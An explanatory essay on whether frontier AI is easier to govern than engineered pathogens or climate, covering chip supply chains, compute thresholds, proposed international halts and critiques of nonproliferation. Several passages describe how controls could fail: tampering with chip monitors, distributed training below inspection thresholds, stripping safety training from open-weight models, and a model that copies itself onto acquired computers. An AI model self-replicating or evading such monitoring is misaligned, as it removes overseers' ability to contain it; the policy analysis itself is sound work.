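# Few actors and compute chokepoints: whether AI is easier to govern than biotechnology and climate

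## Terms and supply chains behind the comparison

People who work on large-scale risks often compare advanced artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pathogens and climate change. Some argue that AI is the easiest of the three to govern. They point out that a handful of laboratories build the most capable systems, a few firms design and make the chips those laboratories need, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. Critics reply that this concentration will not last, and some add that it is itself dangerous.

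The two sides often differ over whose agreement is needed to stop a dangerous activity. One example is a frontier training run, in which a company builds a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The company's leadership can end the run on its own. The owner of the data centre, often a different firm, can also end it, as could a government with authority over either.

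A dangerous pathogen experiment involves more people, and who they are depends on who funds it. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could, for example, make a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, with serious consequences for society. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, describes the approvals required. The lead researcher must assess the project and attest to the result in writing. In doubtful cases the institution's own reviewers and the funding agency assess it again, and it is funded only if an independent government-wide body confirms that the work falls outside the ban. If funded work later appears to meet the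 definition, the researchers must stop at once and give notice within 24 hours. Because the policy works through funding, it largely does not reach a laboratory with no American grant, where the decision rests with the laboratory itself and any regulator in its own country.

A car emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide for every 430 litres of petrol it burns. One driver can prevent that tonne without anyone else's consent, but the world emits tens of billions of tonnes a year, so the driver's choice removes a negligible share of the risk, and someone else may buy the petrol instead. The number of actors who must consent is therefore not very informative unless we also know how much of the risk each one's consent removes. The same is true of AI, because a company that halts its own training run does not stop its rivals' runs.

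### Tractability

Tractability is how much of a problem extra effort would solve. The term comes from cause prioritisation, the practice of comparing problems by the good that one more dollar or one more year of work would do. The careers charity 80,000 Hours calls the same thing solvability, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines it by a thought experiment: if people doubled the direct effort on a problem, what fraction of the remainder would they expect to solve? EA Forum's *ITN framework* traces the idea to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at the grant-research project GiveWell Labs, and to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who put it into formal terms in late 2014:

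- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When the factors are multiplied together, their middle units cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Suppose two problems are equally tractable, so that doubling the effort on either would solve 1% of it, but one receives $100 million a year and the other $10 billion. An extra million dollars would solve a hundred times more of the first problem (0.01% against 0.0001%) because it is more neglected.

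The claim that AI has few actors, even if true, bears only on how tractable the risk is. It is not evidence about how large the risk is or how many people already work on it. A tractable risk can be small. Astronomers have found most of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre by searching for them, yet 80,000 Hours gives identifying all risky asteroids only 4 points out of 16 for scale. Ageing, according to the charity, is behind almost two thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes study its causes, but many scientists believe it is very hard to solve.

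Any advantage in tractability is also limited. 80,000 Hours' scales let importance vary by eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), neglectedness by six and tractability by four. Thomas Kwa argued in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that tractability spans only two or three in practice. If he is right, a problem at the easy end of the range is 100 to 1,000 times more tractable than one at the hard end, and a large enough difference in importance or neglectedness could cancel that advantage.

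80,000 Hours gives a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score as the certainty of solving a tenth of it. An AI agreement among a few firms and states could therefore score well even if it is unlikely in any given year, provided it would cover most of the risk.

### Three supply chains

The AI chain starts with ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuit features smaller than a virus onto silicon. ASML sells them to chip factories. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. It manufactures them for designers such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, and joins each chip to fast memory that comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The finished chips go to data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial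 Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control most of the data centres outside China that can train large models. Developers mostly rent chips there to train their models, then sell access to users, from students using a chatbot to banks that build the model into their software. US export controls cut the Chinese firm Huawei off from TSMC, and Huawei now has its AI chips made through a separate chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

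In biology, the supply chain starts with suppliers of reagents, such as enzymes and the media in which cells grow, and with companies that make DNA to order. A customer sends a sequence as a computer file, and the company builds the strand chemically and ships it. Some suppliers check the sequence and the customer before they ship, which is called synthesis screening. The material goes to a laboratory, which provides equipment, trained staff and containment, and the researcher decides what to make. Work on the most dangerous agents takes place at biosafety levels 3 and 4, the two highest. Most links in this chain also serve a very large ordinary trade, since the same enzymes go into diagnostic tests and vaccine research. A researcher can also bypass the DNA supplier by getting pathogens from wild animals, patients or other laboratories' freezers. Unlike a chatbot, which does nothing until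 somebody runs it, a contagious organism spreads without any further user once it gets out.

The climate chain starts with companies and states that mine coal and pump oil and gas. Refineries turn crude oil into petrol, diesel and jet fuel, while power stations burn coal and gas to make electricity. The final users include drivers, airlines, steelworks and households with gas boilers. The carbon is already in the fuel when it leaves the ground, and nearly all of it becomes carbon dioxide when the fuel burns. Each tonne of carbon yields about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, because every carbon atom combines with two oxygen atoms. A government can therefore tax or cap the same tonne at the well, the refinery or the exhaust pipe, and the total comes out nearly the same. This makes climate well suited to upstream regulation, which applies rules to the producers of an input instead of its final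 users. The other two chains have no quantity that stays so constant, because a chip or a bottle of enzyme does not contain a fixed amount of danger. The fuel chain leaves out some emissions, among them the carbon dioxide that cement kilns drive out of limestone and the methane from cattle and rice fields.

### Training, inference and weights

A modern AI model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by running huge amounts of text or other data through the network. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both need compute, which means the hardware that does the arithmetic and the operations it performs.

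A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second (10^15) would take about 3,200 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Thirty thousand such chips, working together with no loss of efficiency, would take about 39 days. Frontier training therefore takes place in very large clusters of chips, which are expensive and hard to hide.

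Lawmakers have used total FLOP to trigger legal duties, and such a trigger is called a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act places its strictest reporting duties on general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) found that this threshold would cover three or four of the models that existed at the time. A 2023 US executive order, since repealed, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

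Sastry and colleagues estimate that inference, or running a trained model, may take only a few dozen chips for a single copy. But so many people use these models at once that inference uses most AI compute. Amazon's cloud business once estimated that inference made up 90% of its own machine-learning workload. Since 2024, developers have also used extra inference compute to make models more capable. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes how "reasoning models" use this compute while they answer, and so gain ability without being much larger than their predecessors. A threshold that counts only training FLOP does not account for this gain.

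Who can run a model depends on what its developer does with the weights. Closed weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send in requests and receive answers. The developer can refuse a request, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. A developer that releases open weights publishes them, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies. BlueDot Impact cites a team that undid the safety training of Meta's open-weight Llama 2-Chat models for less than $200. Closed weights stay under the developer's control only if its security holds, since a hacker or an insider who steals them can run the model elsewhere.

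### Where to count the actors

In this comparison, an actor is any firm, state, laboratory or person whose own decision can raise or lower the risk. Actors can be counted at three layers of each supply chain.

| Layer | AI | Biology | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of an input | ASML, TSMC, memory makers, chip designers | DNA synthesis companies, reagent makers | Coal, oil and gas producers |
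| Developers of the dangerous thing | Companies that train frontier models | Laboratories that alter pathogens | Refiners and power generators (a loose fit) |
| Users | People and firms that run the models | Anyone who handles or releases the organism | Drivers, households, factories |

The middle row fits climate poorly because a refiner passes on carbon that was already in the oil. In the AI column, open weights blur the boundary between the lower two rows, since a user who can download and retrain a model is also, in a small way, a developer.

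Much of the disagreement about how easy AI is to govern comes from comparing different layers of the supply chain. Comparing ASML, which makes inputs, with the world's drivers, who are end users, makes AI look far easier to govern than climate. Comparing chatbot users with high-containment laboratories makes governing AI look hopeless. Neither comparison is dishonest, but a fair one uses the same layer in each field or explains why control at different layers would have the same effect.

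The choice of layer also depends on the harm in view. The number of people who can obtain a capable model matters for criminal misuse, while only the number of developers matters for damage a system does inside the company that built it, before release. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on use alone would fail against the gravest harms, because inspectors would struggle to find copies that run on little hardware, and a single small-scale use, such as designing a new pathogen, could do disproportionate damage. They propose governing development as well, using compute as the means of control.

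Even within one layer, the number of actors depends on the measure used. Heim and colleagues distinguish the highest capability at a given time from a fixed level of capability. They expect a small number of developers to build the most capable models as long as greater scale keeps yielding gains, while any given level of capability becomes cheaper and more widely available. Whether AI has few developers therefore depends on whether the danger comes from the most capable models of the day or from any model above a fixed level.

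Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon bought more than 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, the processing part of a chip. A limit on packaging would therefore fall almost entirely on AI, while a limit on logic dies would fall mostly on other products.

How broadly someone defines a problem has a similar effect. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems, such as "combating malaria", tend to outscore broad ones, such as "global health", and that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. "Frontier training runs" is a much narrower problem than "climate change". Methane leaks from oil and gas wells would be a closer match to training runs, because they too have identifiable owners at known sites, and stopping them would leave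 most of climate change in place.

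## The case that few actors make AI unusually governable

People who call AI unusually easy to govern are mostly talking about the training of frontier models, and they base the claim on hardware. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, contains an early version. It concerns brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software. Emulation would need enormous computing power, which depends on ever more advanced chip factories. Those factories are expensive and vulnerable to governments, so global regulation of them could delay emulation. Later writers argue much the same about frontier models. In its strongest form, the combined argument has five premises:

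1. The gravest risks come from the most capable AI models, and building one takes, and will go on taking, a very large amount of specialised compute.
2. Governments can find, count and withhold that compute. They cannot reliably do the same with data, algorithms or finished models.
3. A few companies make the chips and the machines that print them, and nobody could replace those companies quickly.
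4. A few governments have authority over these companies and over the leading developers, and they can check one another's compliance.
5. Biology and climate have no comparable input that a few suppliers control and that every dangerous user must buy.

On this view, a few governments could restrain the most dangerous AI development with less cooperation than they would need to prevent engineered pandemics or stop climate change.

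### Why compute is easier to control than other inputs

Sastry and colleagues give the fullest defence of the claims about compute, starting with its importance. The compute used to train notable AI systems has doubled about every six months since 2010, while the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips. They did so because of scaling laws, the pattern in which a model's performance improves smoothly with more compute, more data and a larger network. The first groups to replicate GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, either had a lot of compute themselves or received large grants from organisations that did.

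Sastry and colleagues then argue that compute has four properties that help a regulator. The first is detectability, because the large clusters that train frontier models draw a lot of electricity. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server, its servers would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Such a site needs building permits and a large power connection, and satellites can usually see it. An owner could still hide one underground or inside another industrial building, and finding a data centre does not reveal what its computers are doing.

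Compute is also excludable, which means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. While one customer uses a chip's capacity, nobody else can use that same capacity. Owners of data and algorithms can keep them secret for a time, but after publication anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

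Compute is also measurable. An inspector can count chips, look up their speed and memory, and work out whether a cluster could train a model of a given size. Talent is much harder to measure, and privacy and freedom of association rightly limit what a government may do to researchers.

Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. TSMC and ASML have near-monopolies, and Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips, which most AI developers then used, at over 90%. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the chain. One EUV machine weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

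Sastry and colleagues score compute against the other inputs to AI and against the trained model, based on their own judgement rather than measurement.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
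| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Trained models score high on concentration, presumably because few organisations can produce one at the frontier. But a finished model is only a file, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

### Three powers over AI

Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties can give governments three powers. One is visibility, the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI, which is possible mainly because inspectors can find and count chips. Governments could require cloud providers to identify their largest customers and report big training runs, and could also keep a register of chips. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* explains that fewer than two dozen facilities in the world can produce advanced AI chips, and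 that manufacturers already mark each chip with a unique number that is hard to remove. A register would link each number to an owner and record every sale. Cloud providers might also be able to tell training from inference without reading a customer's data, since a cluster that serves users has constant internet traffic, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site.

Allocation is the ability to influence who gets compute and for what. It depends on excludability, because a government can direct compute only if it can withhold it. A government could give researchers cheap access to compute for work on defences against cyberattacks, or deny chips to a rival state. Heim and colleagues suggest that an alliance of governments could buy a large reserve of compute and release it or hold it back to change the pace of AI progress.

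Enforcement is the ability to act against someone who breaks a rule. A cloud provider can cut off a customer, but Heim and colleagues also describe ways to enforce rules through the chips themselves. Manufacturers could limit how many other chips each one can connect to at high speed, so that buyers could use small groups of chips but not the thousands that a frontier run needs. No such chip existed when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024. They also describe an idea they call more speculative, in which a large training run would start only after several parties had approved it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them.

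The concentrated supply chain makes all three powers easier to use. A government that wants a register or a new chip design has only a few manufacturers to deal with, and anyone who wanted unregistered chips would have to build a factory close to the state of the art. Sastry and colleagues present these mechanisms as possibilities. They disagree among themselves about which are desirable, and some of the mechanisms need basic research before anyone can use them.

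### A short list of firms to supervise

Another version of the argument relies on the small number of developers and hardly depends on chips. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) count five to ten US firms that produce frontier systems. They propose that the law regulate those firms as whole organisations, as it often does with banks and insurers, instead of regulating each model or use. In their example, the rules would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI.

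The lightest rules Ball and Ramakrishnan consider would make firms disclose their riskiest activities and any dangerous capabilities they discover. Stricter ones would require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent safety auditors. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan support some form of transparency requirement and take no position on the rest.

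The number of firms matters because governments have few people who understand frontier AI. A regulator with 100 such experts could assign 10 to 20 to each of five to ten firms. If the rules covered 1,000 firms, it would have one expert for every ten firms. Nuclear-style oversight would still be expensive per firm, but a government could afford it for a handful. Having few firms also makes evasion easier to spot. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that regulators would notice if a frontier developer split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion.

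They reject training compute as the trigger for regulation. Their main example is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed the same year. The argument from few firms can therefore hold even if the argument from few chip suppliers fails, and vice versa. A regulator could still supervise a short list of firms if training compute became a poor guide to danger, and if many more firms reached the frontier, they would still have to buy chips from the same few suppliers. But an American law on developers does not bind a laboratory in China, so proposals to halt AI development worldwide again rely on controlling hardware.

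### What believers would build

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers know how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

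Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for its strictest duties and would rule out a new run on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

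Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, so even at full efficiency, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

To apply the limit, governments would first have to find existing chips, using sales records, electricity data, intelligence services and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. The coalition would then track new chips from the factory to their data centres. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, expects this to be considerably easier than finding old ones, because so few factories are involved. Inspectors would initially have ongoing physical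 access to the monitored chips to check that nobody was using them for banned training.

Under the agreement, owners could keep running existing models. It focuses on training because training requires the most hardware. Barnett notes that a developer may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor even very small clusters.

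The agreement would also restrict research into more capable general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, and to less than one after three, to give the same assurance. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews, intelligence and whistleblower programmes. Inspectors would also confirm that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

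Two governments would lead the agreement, but it would need to bind nearly everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore block chip exports to countries that stayed out, sanction them and, as a last resort, disrupt their AI projects. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking the exposure of secrets and creating openings for authoritarian abuse, but they consider the race to superintelligence worse.

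Other proposals use the same supply chain more or less forcefully. Scharre (2024), in *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think*, proposes that countries sell advanced chips only to states that regulate computing hardware, and that only licensed companies get enough compute to train the most capable models. This would not halt AI development. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent dangerous training runs by restricting access to hardware. An essay on the forum LessWrong proposes a more drastic remedy in its title, *Systematically Dismantle the AI Compute Supply Chain*. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning chips and their supply chain. They thought a country might then need a decade or more to build what superintelligence requires, but they chose the milder plan to preserve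 the use of existing AI.

### Who makes the comparison with biology and climate

Few proponents compare AI with both biology and climate. Most compare it with nuclear weapons. Scharre writes that "only a handful of nations are needed" to control advanced chips, because Taiwan makes them with critical technology from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. His model is the control of weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. He notes that 32 countries operate nuclear power plants but only nine have nuclear weapons. Similarly, *The Feasibility of a Pause*, by the campaign group PauseAI, proposes tracking AI chips the way governments track the elements used in nuclear weapons. PauseAI's *Implementing a Pause internationally* calls the supply chain "relatively easy to control". These sources argue that controlling AI is feasible but do not rank it against biology or climate.

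AI is rarely compared with biology, and even more rarely with climate. The comparisons with biology do not always suggest that AI is easier to govern. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin and Harris (2023) contrast chips and models, which are "absolutely everywhere", with the material inputs to a bioweapons programme. Heim, a researcher on compute governance, answers that governments should limit access to supercomputers, which are much scarcer than chips in general. In online debates about AI risk, some people have also called a ban on gain-of-function research an easier case than AI, and suggested that campaigners win it first.

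The claim that AI is the easiest of the three to govern therefore needs an argument that its proponents have mostly not spelled out. They could argue that AI is easier to govern than biology because researchers can replace ordered DNA with natural samples, whereas advanced chips have no natural source. They could argue that it is easier than climate because cutting emissions means changing how billions of people travel and heat their homes, while a cap on new training runs would mainly constrain a few companies and leave people free to use the models they already have. The cap would still deprive everyone of the benefits of better models.

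### What has to be true

The supply chain was concentrated enough for the argument when Sastry and colleagues described it, but the conclusion depends on how long that lasts. Barnett argues that a training threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and any model trained below the threshold is harmless. If training costs fall fast enough, neither condition will hold, even if ASML keeps its monopoly. The monopoly matters only if buyers cannot get around it by smuggling chips or using a separate supply chain. Supervising individual firms also requires that there continue to be few frontier developers.

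Governments must also want to use their power. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was concerned enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Two states that refuse can block an agreement as effectively as two hundred, and the most important companies have a lot of money at stake. The comparison with biotechnology and climate holds only if DNA suppliers are easier to bypass than chip makers, and fossil fuel producers are more numerous or more resistant to limits than AI developers.

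## The case that the advantage is temporary, overstated or dangerous

Critics dispute different parts of this argument. Those who call the advantage temporary accept that a few firms control advanced chips today, but doubt that a dangerous model will always need so many chips. Those who call it overstated do not believe that control over chips gives lasting control over AI, and some think biology is easier to govern. Those who call it dangerous mostly accept that a few governments could take control of AI development, but worry about what those governments would do next.

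### An advantage that runs out

Barnett wants governments to be able to halt AI development, so he writes as a supporter of the argument. He asks whether governments that one day judged AI too risky could still stop it. He describes fifteen ways they could lose that ability, sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each loss would be to undo.

| What fails | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
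|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Tampering that defeats chip monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new paradigms and inference scaling | Distributed training; failed limits on research | None |
| Containment of dangerous models | Building one; releasing one; releasing one that can run itself | None | None |
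| Political support | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Lobbying by AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

Governments could lose track of AI chips. Smuggled chips leave few records, and a state that expected a ban might stockpile chips in advance or keep inspectors out of its military data centres. Someone might also learn to fool the devices that monitor chips. If that happened, governments could cut power to the chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, but nobody could use the chips in the meantime. Barnett thinks a new way of making AI chips without huge factories is unlikely in the near term, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

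Better algorithms weaken training thresholds by reducing the compute needed for a given capability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year according to estimates Barnett cites. Inference scaling, the method behind reasoning models, is another way around a limit on training. So is distributed training, which spreads one run over many clusters, each too small to attract inspectors. The research limits in MIRI's draft could slow this work, but they would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

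Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. If a company built one and later agreed to delete it, other governments could not confirm that it had done so. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with saved earlier versions, and the developer is well placed to take a copy. A model that could acquire computers and copy itself without human help would be even harder to contain. Barnett cites a RAND report on responses as extreme as electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of the global internet, and doubts that even these would be enough.

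He is more hopeful about politics. Companies will lobby against restraint, and people who rely on AI may oppose it, but he notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

The five losses that Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software, not factories. His paper therefore casts doubt on the premise that dangerous models will keep needing very large amounts of compute, but hardly any on the premise that few firms supply it. The ratings are his own judgement. He also says that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and concludes that governments should act early. The same uncertainty makes it hard to say when it will be too late to act. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Wiblin and Harris suggested in 2023 that within a decade or two a home computer might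 be able to do the work of an AI supercomputer.

To prolong the advantage, Barnett proposes chips that report their location, export controls on chipmaking equipment, and fewer direct chip sales to small buyers, who would rent from large cloud companies instead. These measures would protect control of the hardware but would not slow the improvement of algorithms, which he considers harder to reverse.

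How much it matters that the advantage is temporary depends on the harm. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon keeps falling. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She expects any lasting effort to keep dangerous AI from terrorists to widen in the same way, because a capability that once needed a world-class cluster often runs on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. She does not extend this objection to the frontier, where she writes that export controls could limit how many organisations assemble the largest clusters, even though they are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement.

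Toner would use the delay before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society prepares for what criminals will soon be able to do. Governments could expand the screening of DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies improve their cybersecurity. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also expect limits on the spread of AI to become less feasible as developers multiply, and recommend adaptation alongside such limits. Having few developers makes it easier to delay the spread of a capability, but using the delay well depends on a great many power companies, hospitals, vaccine makers and local governments.

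### Software that spreads like knowledge

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to supervise large AI developers as whole firms, has also reversed the comparison with biology. Mounk, who interviewed him, describes him as the main staff drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan. Ball's earlier essay *AI Biorisk* (Hyperdimensional, early 2024) responds to proposals to regulate AI models because they might help someone make a biological weapon. He argues that software is a form of knowledge and that governments struggle to stop knowledge from spreading. His example is CodonBERT, a model that designs mRNA sequences. Its developers trained it on four Nvidia A10 chips, and he estimates that renting them for the job would cost about $1,000. He thinks the United States would need something like China's internet censorship to keep such tools from criminals.

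Making a pathogen also takes synthesis machines, a laboratory and skilled staff. Ball would put the controls there, with export rules for synthesis equipment, mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders, and identity checks on customers of cloud laboratories, where scientists run automated experiments remotely.

CodonBERT is a problem for the view that only very large training runs matter. It was trained on four A10s, far below the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft agreement, so the agreement would not stop anyone from training a similar model. But CodonBERT is a narrow tool, and it does not show that a small model could be dangerous by itself.

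Ball's comparison is also between the software of AI and the physical equipment of biology. A pathogen's genome sequence is information too, and people can copy it as easily as a model's weights. Chips are as physical as synthesis machines, but the Hyperdimensional essay postpones its discussion of compute. Ball does recommend identity checks on data-centre customers, which is a way of governing compute. His argument favours control at the physical stage in both fields, but it does not show that this stage is easier to control in biology.

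Some of Ball's evidence is out of date. In 2024 he doubted that chatbots gave attackers much beyond what the internet already offered, and cited a RAND experiment that found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with and without them. Toner quotes a later OpenAI assessment that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Ball has since told Wiblin that the use of AI in bioweapons research is "obviously" a real threat model. This makes controls on biological supplies more urgent, but weakens one of his reasons for leaving AI models alone.

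In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as chip export controls, developer licences and bans on open weights. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that a rich state or company can easily afford to train them, and that monitoring data centres becomes less practical as costs fall.

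They also object that nonproliferation leaves society depending on one line of defence. If someone steals the weights of a restricted model, little else prevents its misuse. If many products rely on the same few models, one flaw affects them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If only a few companies can build the best models, only their own researchers get the deep access that safety work requires.

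Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, by which they mean society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they point to programs that search software for security flaws, which have outperformed people for years and which anyone can download. Defenders adopted these programs and had the advantage of fuller access to the systems they were testing. Against biological attacks, they recommend better screening of orders and tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

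The same essay contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium, and claims that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. This claim is too strong for frontier training, where developers still need chips that few firms can make, but it is much more plausible for a model whose weights are already public. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if future AI were a superintelligence, nonproliferation would be appealing, and possibly necessary, because governments can monitor a handful of actors. But they regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss, so much of their disagreement with Barnett is about which danger to prepare for.

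They also concede that resilience is harder to bring about than restrictions on AI companies. It needs action from many agencies, legislators and private organisations, and they do not think the US government is good at coordinating them. Restrictions are more tempting because the president can impose them alone. On this account, having few actors makes controls easier to adopt, and the dispute is about how much of the problem those controls would solve.

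### The power to ration compute

If the controls did work, whoever ran them would decide who could use a resource that much of the economy needs. Critics contrast chips with uranium, which in large quantities has two main uses, weapons and electricity. Governments can therefore watch the power stations and ignore the households they supply. AI chips do all kinds of work, so a regulator looking for forbidden uses may have to examine the legitimate business of companies, universities and private citizens. The most serious version of this objection is that a government could use such a system to make its own rule permanent, which might be worse than the catastrophe the system was meant to prevent.

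Supporters of restraint take the risk of concentrated power seriously. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list authoritarian lock-in, meaning a tyranny that nobody can remove, as one of four sources of catastrophe, along with loss of control over AI, misuse and war between great powers. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the chip supply chain gives restraint significant leverage, and he supports building the capacity to use it. He warns that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power, especially if they allowed safety research to continue and approved new systems once these were safe enough. Somebody would have to make those decisions. A flat ban leaves officials less discretion, but it also blocks any safe systems they might have approved. A company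 that slows down by itself needs no authority over anyone else, but its rivals can carry on.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take closer control of frontier AI on national-security grounds, with or without a treaty. He fears that intelligence agencies or political appointees would end up in charge, so he proposes dividing authority between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies.

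Controls can also protect the companies and countries that already lead. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found that only 30 countries had public cloud regions with the graphics chips used for AI. China and the United States had 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world had 52. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so Gomes sees open weights as one of their main routes to AI that they can run and adapt themselves. He argues that if governments restricted open weights and offered nothing in return, these countries would depend more on foreign cloud companies, and some users would move to unsupervised suppliers. Barnett's proposal to steer small buyers towards large cloud companies would make tracking easier but would also increase this dependence.

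Some of Gomes's evidence for this displacement is weak. He cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their staff used prohibited public AI tools. Staff breaking office rules is little evidence of what governments or criminals do when they lose access to a model's weights. His cases of chip smuggling are more relevant because they involve buyers evading a government restriction.

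Ball has also told Wiblin that he worries about "power imbalances" if AI companies become enormous. He objects to restricted access on commercial grounds as well. Willison (2026) quotes his argument that investors are not building $100 billion data centres to serve only the companies that the US government approves. Developers earn most from a model in the first few months after release, so long delays could undermine the investment that pays for the next one.

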